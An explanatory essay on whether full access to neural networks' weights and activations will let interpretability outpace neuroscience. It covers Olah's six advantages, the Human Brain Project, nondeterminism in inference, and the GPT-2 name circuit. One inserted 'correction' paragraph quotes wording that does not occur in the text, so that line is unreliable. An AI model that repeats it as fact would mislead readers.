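# Perfect observability of neural networks as a reason to expect faster progress than in biology

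## What is the argument from full access, and who makes it?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers inside the network a little at a time until the outputs are right, so nobody writes its rules by hand. The finished network often works well even though nobody can say how. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out which internal parts do what, and why a given input leads to a given output.

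Neuroscientists have asked a similar question about brains for about a century and have only partial answers. People who study artificial networks have one large advantage over them. They can read every number inside a network, rerun it on the same input as often as they like, alter any part, and differentiate it, which means computing how the output would respond to a tiny change anywhere inside. Together these abilities are called full access, and observability is the ability to read the numbers. The argument from full access is that this advantage will let researchers understand networks much faster than biologists have come to understand organisms. Its critics mostly accept that the advantage exists but dispute the forecast.

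### A network small enough to read

*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) opens with McCulloch and Pitts, two pioneers of the field, who wrote every connection of their small logic networks by hand, so that the numbers themselves showed how the networks worked. A network of that kind fits in a paragraph. A stairwell has one light and a switch at each end, and the light should be on when exactly one switch is up. Let L and R be 1 when the left or right switch is up and 0 when it is down. Two units, A and B, sit between the switches and the light:

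A = max(0, L + R)
B = max(0, L + R − 1)
Light = A − 2B

The "max(0, …)" sets a unit to zero when its sum would be negative, and the light is on when its value is above zero. The multipliers are called weights, and they set how strongly each unit affects others. Here they are 1 from each switch to each middle unit, then 1 and −2 from the middle units to the light. In a real network, training determines the weights. The values of A and B for a given input are activations, and one run from switches to light is a forward pass.

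| Left | Right | A | B | Light | Light with B set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The last column shows an ablation, which removes a component's contribution, here by setting it to zero. Researchers also replace it with its average or its value on another input. Without B, the first three rows stay right and the fourth goes wrong, so B's role must involve both switches being up. Activation patching is more precise, replacing an activation in one run with its value from another. Copying B's value of 1 from the bottom row into the run where only the left switch is up lowers Light from 1 to −1, so B alone is enough to turn the light off.

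The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each internal value or weight, and one backward pass through the network computes all of these rates. With both switches up, the rate is −2 for B and 1 for A. Raising the left switch's value slightly would lower the output at a rate of 1, because the change contributes 1 through A and −2 through B.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in activation space. If A and B are the two axes of a graph, the property "the switches disagree" lies along the direction that goes one step forward in A and two steps back in B, rather than along either axis. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out one identifiable computation, and in this case the whole network is one. One explanation of it might be that A counts the raised switches, and B responds only when both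 are up and cancels the count. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network does. This explanation reproduces all four rows, so its faithfulness is perfect on these inputs.

Even a network this simple is worth looking inside, because another network could turn the light on and off in exactly the same cases by a different method. It could use C = max(0, L − R) and D = max(0, R − L), with Light = C + D. Watching the switches and the bulb would not distinguish the two networks. Neither would the equivalent of a connectome, the map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, because in both networks each switch feeds both middle units and both units feed the light. Full access includes the weights, which differ between the networks. It therefore provides identifiability in the stairwell example, meaning that the available data single out one explanation rather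 than several that fit equally well.

Large networks are harder to understand, partly because of superposition, the storage of more features than there are units. Suppose two units must register three things: left switch up, right switch up, and a fire alarm. The network might store the left switch as (1, 0), the right switch as (0, 1) and the alarm as (1, 1). Each unit then responds to two unrelated things, and the scheme works only if no two of the three happen together, since two raised switches look exactly like an alarm. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) argue in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that short phrases suit this kind of storage because they exclude one another, as the same words can't read both "social security" and "prime factors". They also guess that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had information on more people than its roughly five million neurons, so it could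 not have used a separate neuron for each person.

The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Given (1, 1), it would tend to activate the one alarm feature rather than the two switch features, which would be wrong on the evening when both switches are up.

Real networks have billions of weights, but the task is the same in kind. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares it to reverse-engineering a compiled program when you have all the machine code but no record of the programmer's intentions. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, worked out from the weights of a small network how it did modular addition (clock arithmetic). It used Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities, a method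 he hadn't expected. Results for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are more limited. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), current methods explain a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons.

### The precedent of the brain

Doubt about the forecast usually starts from neuroscience. Some very basic matters in the field remain open, though textbooks can give the impression of a finished catalogue of brain regions and their functions. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's report from the field's largest conference, describes a long tutorial on how to compare one set of neural recordings with another, a task with many defensible methods and no best one.

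The Human Brain Project is an expensive cautionary tale. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, claimed in a 2009 TED talk that he would build a digital version of the human brain within ten years. *How Blue is the Sky?* traces the history of that claim. The European Union launched the project in 2013 with Markram as its founding director. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, the project expected €1 billion and got €607 million, involved around 500 scientists over a decade, and did not achieve its goal of simulating the whole brain. In 2014 its leaders cut much of the research on cognition, 18 laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest.

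The project's researchers did build 3D maps of around 200 brain regions, identify six previously unknown regions of the prefrontal cortex, and produce a model of one part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. The European Commission, which paid for much of the project, prefers to stress medical results, such as a technology that restores some sight to blind people.

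This failure is weak evidence about how hard brains are. In *Flagship Afterthoughts* (2023), Yves Frégnac, who took part in the project's early phase, blames much of the failure on management, including the 52 well-paid administrative posts filled at the outset. He adds that most participants were convinced from the beginning that nobody would simulate a whole human brain in ten years.

One of Frégnac's observations does bear directly on the argument from full access, though. He holds that whole-brain simulation proved harder than expected because new concepts were lacking as well as technology, and better instruments don't supply concepts. Anyone who has a network's weights already has what the Human Brain Project was aiming for, a complete working copy in a computer, but still lacks an explanation of how the network works. So a perfect simulation evidently doesn't amount to understanding,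 and the optimist has to say what full access provides beyond a simulation.

### Olah's six advantages

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the fullest early version of the argument in a short essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (March 2021). Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, describes Olah as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding the inner workings of neural networks, which conventional wisdom had for decades held to be impossible. In the essay, Olah admits that he knows little about neuroscience but says he is struck by how much easier his own job is, and he gives six reasons why.

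Olah starts with recording. A neuroscientist can record from only some neurons, can't fully control which ones, and can show the animal a limited number of stimuli. In an artificial network, Olah can record every neuron's response to millions of images, without noise or synaptic fatigue. If he forgot to record something, he can go back to the same neurons, which haven't changed. He then turns to the weights. Even a complete connectome wouldn't show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. This matters because networks can have identical wiring and differ only in their weights, as the stairwell networks do.

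Olah's third advantage concerns the number of parts to study and has little to do with access. In networks that process images, designers make many neurons share the same weights, so the same edge detector appears at every position in the picture. Olah calls this weight-tying and thinks people underrate it. The human primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, has about 150 million neurons. The early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, have about 1,000 distinct neurons on a generous count, few enough for one person to study them all. This advantage has weakened more than the others on his list, because GPT-3 has five million neurons, too many for anyone to study one by one.

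Fourth, researchers can separate cause from correlation. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting a whole head, an ear, or something in the background that tends to accompany dogs. Olah's remedy is feature visualization, which starts from random noise and adjusts the image until the neuron responds strongly. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it made the neuron respond more. If only an eye appears, the neuron is probably an eye detector. He notes that the result depends on the constraints the researcher imposes to keep the image from becoming noise. Neuroscientists have tried something similar using an artificial network as a stand-in for the biological neuron, but then the image may contain things that excite the stand-in but not the real cell.

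Fifth, intervention is trivial in a neural network, where anyone can ablate a neuron or fix its value with a line of code. Neuroscientists regard optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on or off, as a major advance. Olah cites three examples of intervention in networks. One study removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating neurons, another made a game-playing agent unable to see one enemy without affecting its other skills, and in a third case researchers rebuilt a large part of a network from scratch and put it back in.

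The last advantage is that everyone can study the same specimen. Two mice of the same species have different brains, and a scientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it because the probe comes out or the animal dies. Olah and his collaborators all know that a particular unit in InceptionV1 detects cars, and Olah once recognised the network's neurons by eye in a picture posted by a colleague elsewhere. He describes thousands of these shared "footholds". This advantage seems the least dramatic, but it may matter most for a science because it lets results accumulate. The essay takes for granted that researchers can get the weights, but outsiders can't study the same network if a company keeps its weights private.

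*Correction to the paragraph above: the sentence beginning "This one seems" came out garbled. It should read: "This is the least dramatic item on the list, yet it may matter most for a science, because it lets results accumulate."*

Olah makes no forecast in the essay, but concludes that researchers had better exploit these advantages ruthlessly if they are to make rapid progress where neuroscientists have only begun to understand the brain. In a rough note from later that year, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), he again names access to the weights as a great advantage over neuroscience, and compares his field to the first anatomists, who described structures without yet having the principles that organise them. According to the attendee, he told the neuroscientists at the 2026 conference that language models are easier to study than brains, and that if people can't figure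 out the models, they probably can't figure out the brain either.

### Where the two sides part

In late 2022, an exchange on an online forum for AI safety researchers contrasted Olah's kind of reasoning with the Human Brain Project. A researcher with a background in biology wrote the opening post. He agreed that neural network researchers can get internal data far more easily than neuroscientists, but expected this to make their progress only moderately faster. He cited computational irreducibility, the idea that no method can predict the behavior of some complex systems faster than running them. He thought easier access to the internals would not reduce that obstacle.

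One respondent's list of advantages overlaps with Olah's and adds to it. Researchers can easily read any weight or activation at any time, take gradients of many different quantities, design networks and training procedures that make interpretation easier, watch a network change throughout its training, and train small versions on toy tasks. He also suggested that safety may require only coarse predictions. Nobody can predict each move of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Another respondent, who had worked in neuroscience, said that a network experiment means loading the model, making a precise change, looking at a huge number of outputs and repeating the process, while a brain experiment can mean training mice for months and then collecting noisy data from a small sample.

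The optimists had the stronger arguments about access and about what needs predicting. But the first respondent conceded that interpretability might prove intractable in the near future, and that the difficulty of understanding the brain is some evidence for this. Nobody in the exchange tried to estimate how much of neuroscience's slowness comes from poor access, which we would need to know to tell whether full access offers a moderate gain or a large one.

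Gurnee and colleagues are more hopeful, and believe researchers can fully reverse-engineer networks. In an appendix they describe "artificial neuroscience" as unusually open to the scientific method, because researchers can run arbitrary counterfactual experiments, iterate rapidly with few resources, observe the whole network and take measurements as precise as the computer's own arithmetic. Yet they also believe that full reverse-engineering will take an amount of effort comparable to the interpretation of biological systems. Progress could still be faster than in biology, but fitting that much effort into a few years would require a great many people or a great deal of automation.

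Nanda, a co-author of that paper, described this access on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025. To find where a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, he can make one part of the model process Jordan's name while the rest processes Babe Ruth's, and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can rerun a human brain under identical conditions with one such change. He then explained why this access hasn't been enough. Researchers often don't know what they are looking for, and models compress their concepts in ways that lose information. There is often no ground truth, so researchers may not be able to tell whether a false answer is a lie or a mistake. A model also does many things in parallel, so the answer "basketball" may come from a stored fact, the word "Jordan" alone, and basketball being a common sport, all acting together. Nanda no longer hopes to understand everything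 important in a model, but he still expects the field to be useful. He pointed out that the field has a couple of hundred people and a few years behind it, while neuroscience has had decades.

### The premises

Put in order, the argument needs three premises:

1. Researchers have far better access to networks than biologists have to organisms.
2. Poor access is what mainly slows biology.
3. Nothing equally large works against the people who study networks.

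Hardly anyone disputes the claim about access, at least for researchers who hold the weights. The claim about biology is much shakier. Frégnac's complaint about missing concepts counts against it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also weaken it in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, where they argue that neuroscience and interpretability share a bottleneck in getting from observations to a justified explanation. If they are right, full access helps network researchers quickly reach the step where neuroscientists are already stuck.

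The size of modern networks, superposition, and a possible lack of modularity may offset the advantage of full access. Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with one another, and brains may have more of it than artificial networks. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* notes that brains spend energy on long or widespread computation, which favours keeping it local, and that brain regions are roughly specialised. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) likewise suggests that energy efficiency and the fact that neurons can't fire at negative rates make the brain a more interpretable network than people often think.

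The argument from full access can lead to two conclusions. The modest one is that the study of neural networks will move faster than biology has. The strong one is that it will move fast enough for people to understand the largest models while that knowledge can still affect how companies build and use them. Olah's list supports the modest conclusion. Nanda agrees with nearly everything on the list but rejects the strong conclusion.

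### What faster access can buy

A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the premise about biology. This is an illustration with invented values, and the formula is the one computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Suppose a fraction f of research time goes on getting data, and that part becomes S times faster while the rest, the thinking, stays as it was. Work that took 1 unit of time now takes (1 − f) + f/S, so

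speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

| Share of time spent getting data (f) | Data 10 times faster | Data 1,000 times faster | Data instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Once data comes quickly, getting it even faster barely speeds up research unless f, the share of research time spent getting data, is very close to 1. Anyone who expects a hundredfold gain has to believe that biologists spend at least 99 per cent of their time getting data and almost none interpreting it.

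The remaining part, the thinking, may also take a different amount of time for networks than for organisms. If it takes k times as long, (1 − f) becomes k(1 − f). With f at 0.8, S at 1,000 and k at 5, the speed-up is about 1, so the advantage disappears. But fast experiments also rule out bad ideas early, which could push k below 1, and with k at one half the speed-up is about 10. That gain would support the modest conclusion, but it would also mean that ten years of work on networks gets as far as a hundred years of neuroscience, which has not yet produced a full account of any human brain.

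## What can be recorded, copied and replayed exactly?

Researchers get data from a neural network by running it and saving the numbers it computes along the way. This is quick and precise, but recording everything takes an enormous amount of disk space. Repeating a run gives exactly the same numbers only under certain conditions, and most people can't record anything from the strongest models.

### Recording a forward pass

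A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take a model with 32 layers that represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. A forward pass goes like this:

1. The program splits the text into tokens and looks up a starting list of 4,096 numbers for each.
2. The first layer updates these lists. One part of it, attention, moves information between tokens, and another part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately.
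3. Each part adds its result to the token's list, which therefore holds a running total. Researchers call this total the residual stream.
4. The other 31 layers do the same in turn. The program then converts the final list into a score for every token that could come next.

The program computes all these numbers anyway, so recording them only takes an instruction to copy them. A researcher attaches a short function, called a hook, to some point in the program, and the function saves the numbers whenever a run reaches that point. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, recorded three points in each layer of Gemma 2, a family of models whose weights Google has published. They saved the output of attention, the output of the MLP, and the running total after both, leaving out tokens that only mark the start or end of a text or fill empty space. Google DeepMind (2024)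 also published Mishax, the in-house tool used for much of this work.

The researcher then has a block of numbers, one for each token, layer and unit. For the token "Jordan" at layer 12, there are 4,096 numbers, with no labels to show what any of them represents.

The recordings are also very large. For the model above, storing just the running total at 2 bytes per value takes

32 layers × 4,096 values × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes, or about 262 KB, per token.

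The recording takes 262 MB for a thousand tokens, a page or two of text, and about 262 TB for a billion tokens. The text of those billion tokens would fit in about 4 GB, so the recording is some 65,000 times larger than the text. Recording three points per layer instead of one roughly triples the total, and storing each value in 4 bytes instead of 2 doubles it again.

Lieberum and colleagues recorded activations from the Gemma 2 models and used them to train sparse autoencoders. Recordings for eight billion tokens at one point in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 TiB (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes), and the whole project saved about 20 PiB, or roughly 22,500 terabytes. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders, with over 30 million learned features in total. The training took more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind's *Gemma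 Scope 2* (2025) did the same for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The project stored about 110 petabytes, nearly five times as much, and trained over a trillion parameters.

Both releases consist of the dictionaries, and anyone who wants the activations can run the open model and record them again. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. But they had enough disk space, and they needed to read from it at more than 1 GiB per second to train one autoencoder on the 9-billion-parameter model without delays. A small university group will more often save little and rerun the model when it needs other activations, which works best if the second run matches the first.

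### Does the same input give the same result?

Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, and most of that variation is deliberate. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program samples one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token. Sampling doesn't prevent researchers from replaying a run, because they can turn it off or reuse the same random numbers.

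But the output can still vary at temperature zero because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4 = 1234, it rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240. Real machines keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, gives an example with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different answers.

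He shows that a common explanation for why the order changes from one run to the next is mostly wrong for language models. The explanation was that a graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, he got identical bits every time. He also notes that a normal forward pass uses no operation whose result depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

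He found that the cause is the batch size. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the software splits up the additions differently for batches of different sizes, because that is faster. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the row is alone on the GPU, the software may give half of it to each of two processors and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds the numbers from left to right. The last digits of the result may differ. Users can't control how many other people are sending requests, so the variation looks random to them.

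To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

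A rounding error changes the text only when two candidate tokens are almost tied, but the changed token then becomes part of the input for everything after it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, saw the same pattern in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again mixed with other traffic. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and almost no tokens matched after it.

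The fix in the Thinking Machines post is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The fix slows generation, because the fixed order rules out some of the faster ways of splitting the work. Generating 1,000 short answers with a smaller Qwen model on one GPU took 26 seconds by default, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention code. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, later reduced the overhead to about 34 per cent.

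Other measurements show larger slowdowns. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang at a combined 931 tokens per second, and when one of them needed a repeatable answer, all 11 slowed to a combined 415. Zhao and colleagues report throughput losses of up to 74 per cent, which means the same work takes nearly four times as long. These figures come from different models, machines and loads, so they don't contradict each other. Slowdowns like these explain why companies rarely serve models with repeatable answers.

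Both teams propose faster methods, which rely on the fact that most standard software already gives the same result whenever the batch has the same shape, so only the shape needs controlling. Gond and colleagues let the model generate text at full speed, then recheck its recent tokens in blocks of a fixed size and go back to the last matching token if there is a difference. More than half of requests require no going back. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt on its own, then pad the batch with dummy entries to a constant size. One generation step with Qwen3-235B took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with a fixed order of addition, and 32.6 with padding.

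Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only on the same hardware, with the same software and the same division of the model between GPUs. Changing the GPU can change the arithmetic. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports bit-identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU, but only for the linear layers, which are one part of a model. *Vosti* (2026) points out that output can also vary when a server cuts a long prompt into pieces or reuses stored results from an earlier request, so the whole system has to be consistent.

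Most of this is a problem for companies with many users. A researcher who has the weights can run them on one machine, keep the batch size fixed, and in most cases get the same bits back with little or no slowdown. There are a few exceptions. For example, Zhao and colleagues had to use a slower version of one common method of adding up results across several GPUs. A researcher can also save the text the model wrote and feed it back in instead of generating it again. The words then can't diverge, and the only remaining differences are in the last digits of the activations. Those are usually far too small to affect an experiment such as activation patching, which looks for changes large enough to alter an answer.

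People who control the machine can replay a network exactly if they fix the batch, the hardware and the software. Somebody who sends questions to a company's server can't fix any of these. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which hosted models, run repeatedly with settings that should have given identical answers, had gaps of up to 70 per cent between their best and worst scores on a task.

### Copies and checkpoints

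A network's weights are stored in a file that can be copied exactly. Two laboratories with the same file have the same network to study, as Olah and his collaborators did with InceptionV1, and the activations they record for the same input will agree except perhaps in the last digits.

Copies are also expendable, because a researcher can reload the network if an experiment ruins it. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah writes that he cares a great deal about animal welfare and is glad that he never has to decide whether an experiment justifies an animal's suffering or get an ethics board to approve it. He adds that people should think critically about whether artificial networks might at some point deserve moral consideration.

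Anyone can look up the same numbered feature in the published dictionaries for Gemma and test it, so the dictionaries play roughly the same role for language models that Olah's shared footholds played for InceptionV1. But they are specific to one model. When Google moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, had to train a new set, with new features to interpret. Biologists who study mice don't have to start again with a different animal every year or two. Network researchers could also stay with one old model, and Olah's group learned a lot by doing so, but those who want to understand current systems have to keep switching to new models.

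Copying also lets researchers study how a network developed. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate stages. A researcher can load a series of them and look for when an ability or circuit first appears. It would be even better to rerun training from a checkpoint, perhaps with one batch of data removed, to see whether the circuit still forms.

Training is harder to rerun exactly than a forward pass. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that some developers publish their data and training recipe along with the weights. One example is Pythia, a 2023 suite of models for analysing how language models change with training and size. Even someone who follows such a recipe faithfully gets slightly different weights because of rounding. The "deterministic mode" in the usual software makes a computation repeatable only on the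 same machine.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can replay any step and get identical bits, even on a laptop. They fixed the order of every addition, made the order of the training text independent of the number of machines, and replaced the usual random number generators, which give different numbers on different chips. An auditor's computer does the work of each of the original cluster's 48 GPUs in turn, adds the results in the original order, updates the weights and compares the outcome with the published record. The release includes the full dataset and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

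Their figures allow a rough estimate of how long a rerun takes. A step in the main phase of training used about 4.7 million tokens, and eight GPUs together processed about 42,000 tokens a second. At that speed, a single GPU of the same kind would need about 15 minutes per step and roughly a day to get from one checkpoint to the next. That is slow, but a student could do it. Nobody could check the whole run this way, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each verify a few steps.

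Exactness also slowed the developers, whose training ran at about a fifth of the speed of well-optimised ordinary software. Partly for that reason, they trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, OLMo 2 1B, and their model does worse on benchmarks. The method may still spread, because repeatable computation has commercial uses. Companies improve their models by having them write answers and rewarding the good ones. In a Thinking Machines experiment, this kind of training collapsed partway through when the software that wrote the answers and the software that trained the model rounded numbers differently. Training went smoothly when their results matched to the last bit, though a standard statistical correction also worked. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4, from a leading Chinese developer,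 as deterministic from end to end.

### Who has the weights

Outsiders can't replay DeepSeek's training, even if it is fully deterministic, because they don't have everything that went into it. Access depends on what a developer chooses to publish, and Donaghy and colleagues sort models into tiers accordingly.

| Tier | Examples | What outsiders can record | What they can replay of the training |
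|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | Answers only, through a company's interface | Nothing |
| Open weights | Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM | Every activation and weight | Nothing exactly, as developers disclose data and methods only in part |
| Open source | OLMo, Apertus, Marin, Pythia | Every activation and weight | The recipe, which yields a similar model |
| Fully auditable | Open-1B | Every activation and weight | Each step, bit for bit |

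The more commercially important models tend to be less open. The only model that outsiders can replay completely has 1.6 billion parameters and mediocre scores, while the models most people use are closed. Outside researchers therefore do most of their work on open-weight models, which are enough for almost every experiment that starts from a finished network. Open weights don't help much with questions about where a behaviour came from. Donaghy and colleagues note that users of such a model can't know what biases its developer trained into it, and that some are hard to find until somebody thinks to test for them.

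With a closed model, an outsider can vary the prompt and read the answer, which is closer to the position of a psychologist than a neuroscientist. The model may also change between experiments, since the company decides which one answers. A company could run outsiders' experiments on its own machines and return the activations without handing over the weights. That would give researchers recordings and perhaps interventions, but they would have to trust the company about which model it had run.

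The companies' own employees have full access to the closed models. This supports the case for fast progress, since some of the best-funded interpretability teams work there, but outsiders' lack of access removes much of what Olah valued in a shared specimen. Anyone can check the dictionaries that Google DeepMind's team has published for Gemma, but no outside laboratory could load Gemini's weights to check a feature the team reported there.

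## Can every possible intervention be tried?

Anyone with the weights can alter a network and rerun it in a fraction of a second, so researchers can try altering each part on its own. They can't try every combination of parts, even in a small network, and the combinations matter for understanding how the network works.

### Ways to remove or replace a part

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the GPT-2 language models, which OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it favours "Mary" as the next word. To find out which parts of the model produce this answer, researchers need to measure how strongly the model favours it. A common measure is the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on sentences like this one, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times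 as probable as the wrong one.

Let F(x) be the logit difference on sentence x, and let c be some component of the model. The researcher runs the model on x again but sets c to a replacement value v, and the program computes everything after c as usual. Then

effect of replacing c = F(x, with c set to v) − F(x)

If F drops from 3.5 to 1.5, the effect is −2, so the component was helping. The common methods differ mainly in the choice of v.

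| Method | Replacement value v | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Later parts may rely on the component's usual level, so a zero can upset them for reasons unrelated to the task |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over a set of reference inputs | Perhaps no single input produces that average |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another input, picked at random | Results vary from pick to pick, so researchers average over many |
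| Activation patching | Its value on an input chosen to differ in one respect | The answer depends on the input chosen |

Path patching is more selective than any of these. Replacing a component's output normally affects everything downstream, which mixes many effects together. In path patching, the researcher replaces the output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the final scores, while the other components still receive the original. This separates a component's direct effect from its effects through other components.

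### The name circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small picks the right name. Each of the model's 12 layers has 12 attention heads. A head attends to some earlier tokens, meaning it gives them more weight than others, and copies information from them to the current token.

They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. The reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", where no name is the obvious answer. The average still contains the information that a name comes next, but not which name.

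Wang and colleagues then worked backwards from the output. Path patching to the final scores showed that only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Three of these attended mostly to "Mary" and copied whatever name they attended to, so the researchers called them name movers. To check the copying, they computed what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time for the name movers, against less than 20 per cent for an average head.

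The researchers then looked for what made the name movers attend to "Mary". Path patching led to four heads in the seventh and eighth layers, counting from zero, that stop the name movers from attending to "John". Those heads depend on earlier ones that detect a repeated name. In effect, the circuit lists the names, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. The removal depends largely on the repeated name's position. When the researchers patched in signals from sentences where the first "John" stood elsewhere, the logit difference fell almost as much as when they patched the four inhibiting heads themselves. Patching from sentences with a different name in the same place had little effect.

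The circuit has 26 heads. With all the other heads mean-ablated, the logit difference was 3.10 instead of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues also used the explanation to make a prediction, which held. If the model works by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. They admit that somebody could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

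This result concerns a 2019 model, and when Wang and colleagues took a first look at the next size up, GPT-2 medium, they found heads that did not fit the pattern. The circuit still became a standard test case, and later work has explained some of it further. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, located the position signal in a single direction of the model's activations and confirmed its role with further experiments. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small gets the answer right only about 80 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues had reported 99.3 per cent because they counted how often the model ranked the right name above the wrong one, even if it ranked another word above both. Newer models also know about the circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5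 describes the main types of head, although it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Wang's group at Redwood Research and Berkeley. Tests of whether an AI system can discover circuits by itself therefore now need a different example.

### Counting the experiments

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A computer that makes 100 runs a second could remove each head in turn, for one sentence and one kind of ablation, in about 1.4 seconds.

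| Heads removed together | Number of experiments | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 1.4 seconds |
| 2 | 10,296 | Under 2 minutes |
| 3 | 487,344 | About 80 minutes |
| 4 | 17,178,876 | About 2 days |
| Any number | About 2 × 10^43 | About 7 × 10^33 years |

Each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads is either in or out of a subset, so there are 2^144 subsets. Every extra head doubles the number, so a faster computer helps little. At 100 runs a second, testing every subset of 23 heads takes about a day. A machine a billion times faster could test every subset of only 52 heads in a day.

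The 144 single ablations don't settle everything, because effects don't simply add up in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found that the model could still do the task when they removed any single MLP other than the first, but not when they removed all the MLPs after the first together. A complete set of single removals, like those geneticists have made for the genes of some microbes, would have suggested that almost none of these MLPs mattered.

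Wang and colleagues give a toy example of the difficulty. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, either of which can do the job. A researcher who finds one of them will see that it reproduces the model's behaviour and may stop there. To catch this mistake, they propose a test they call completeness. If K is any set of heads in the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the whole model should leave the same score:

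F(circuit without K) ≈ F(model without K)

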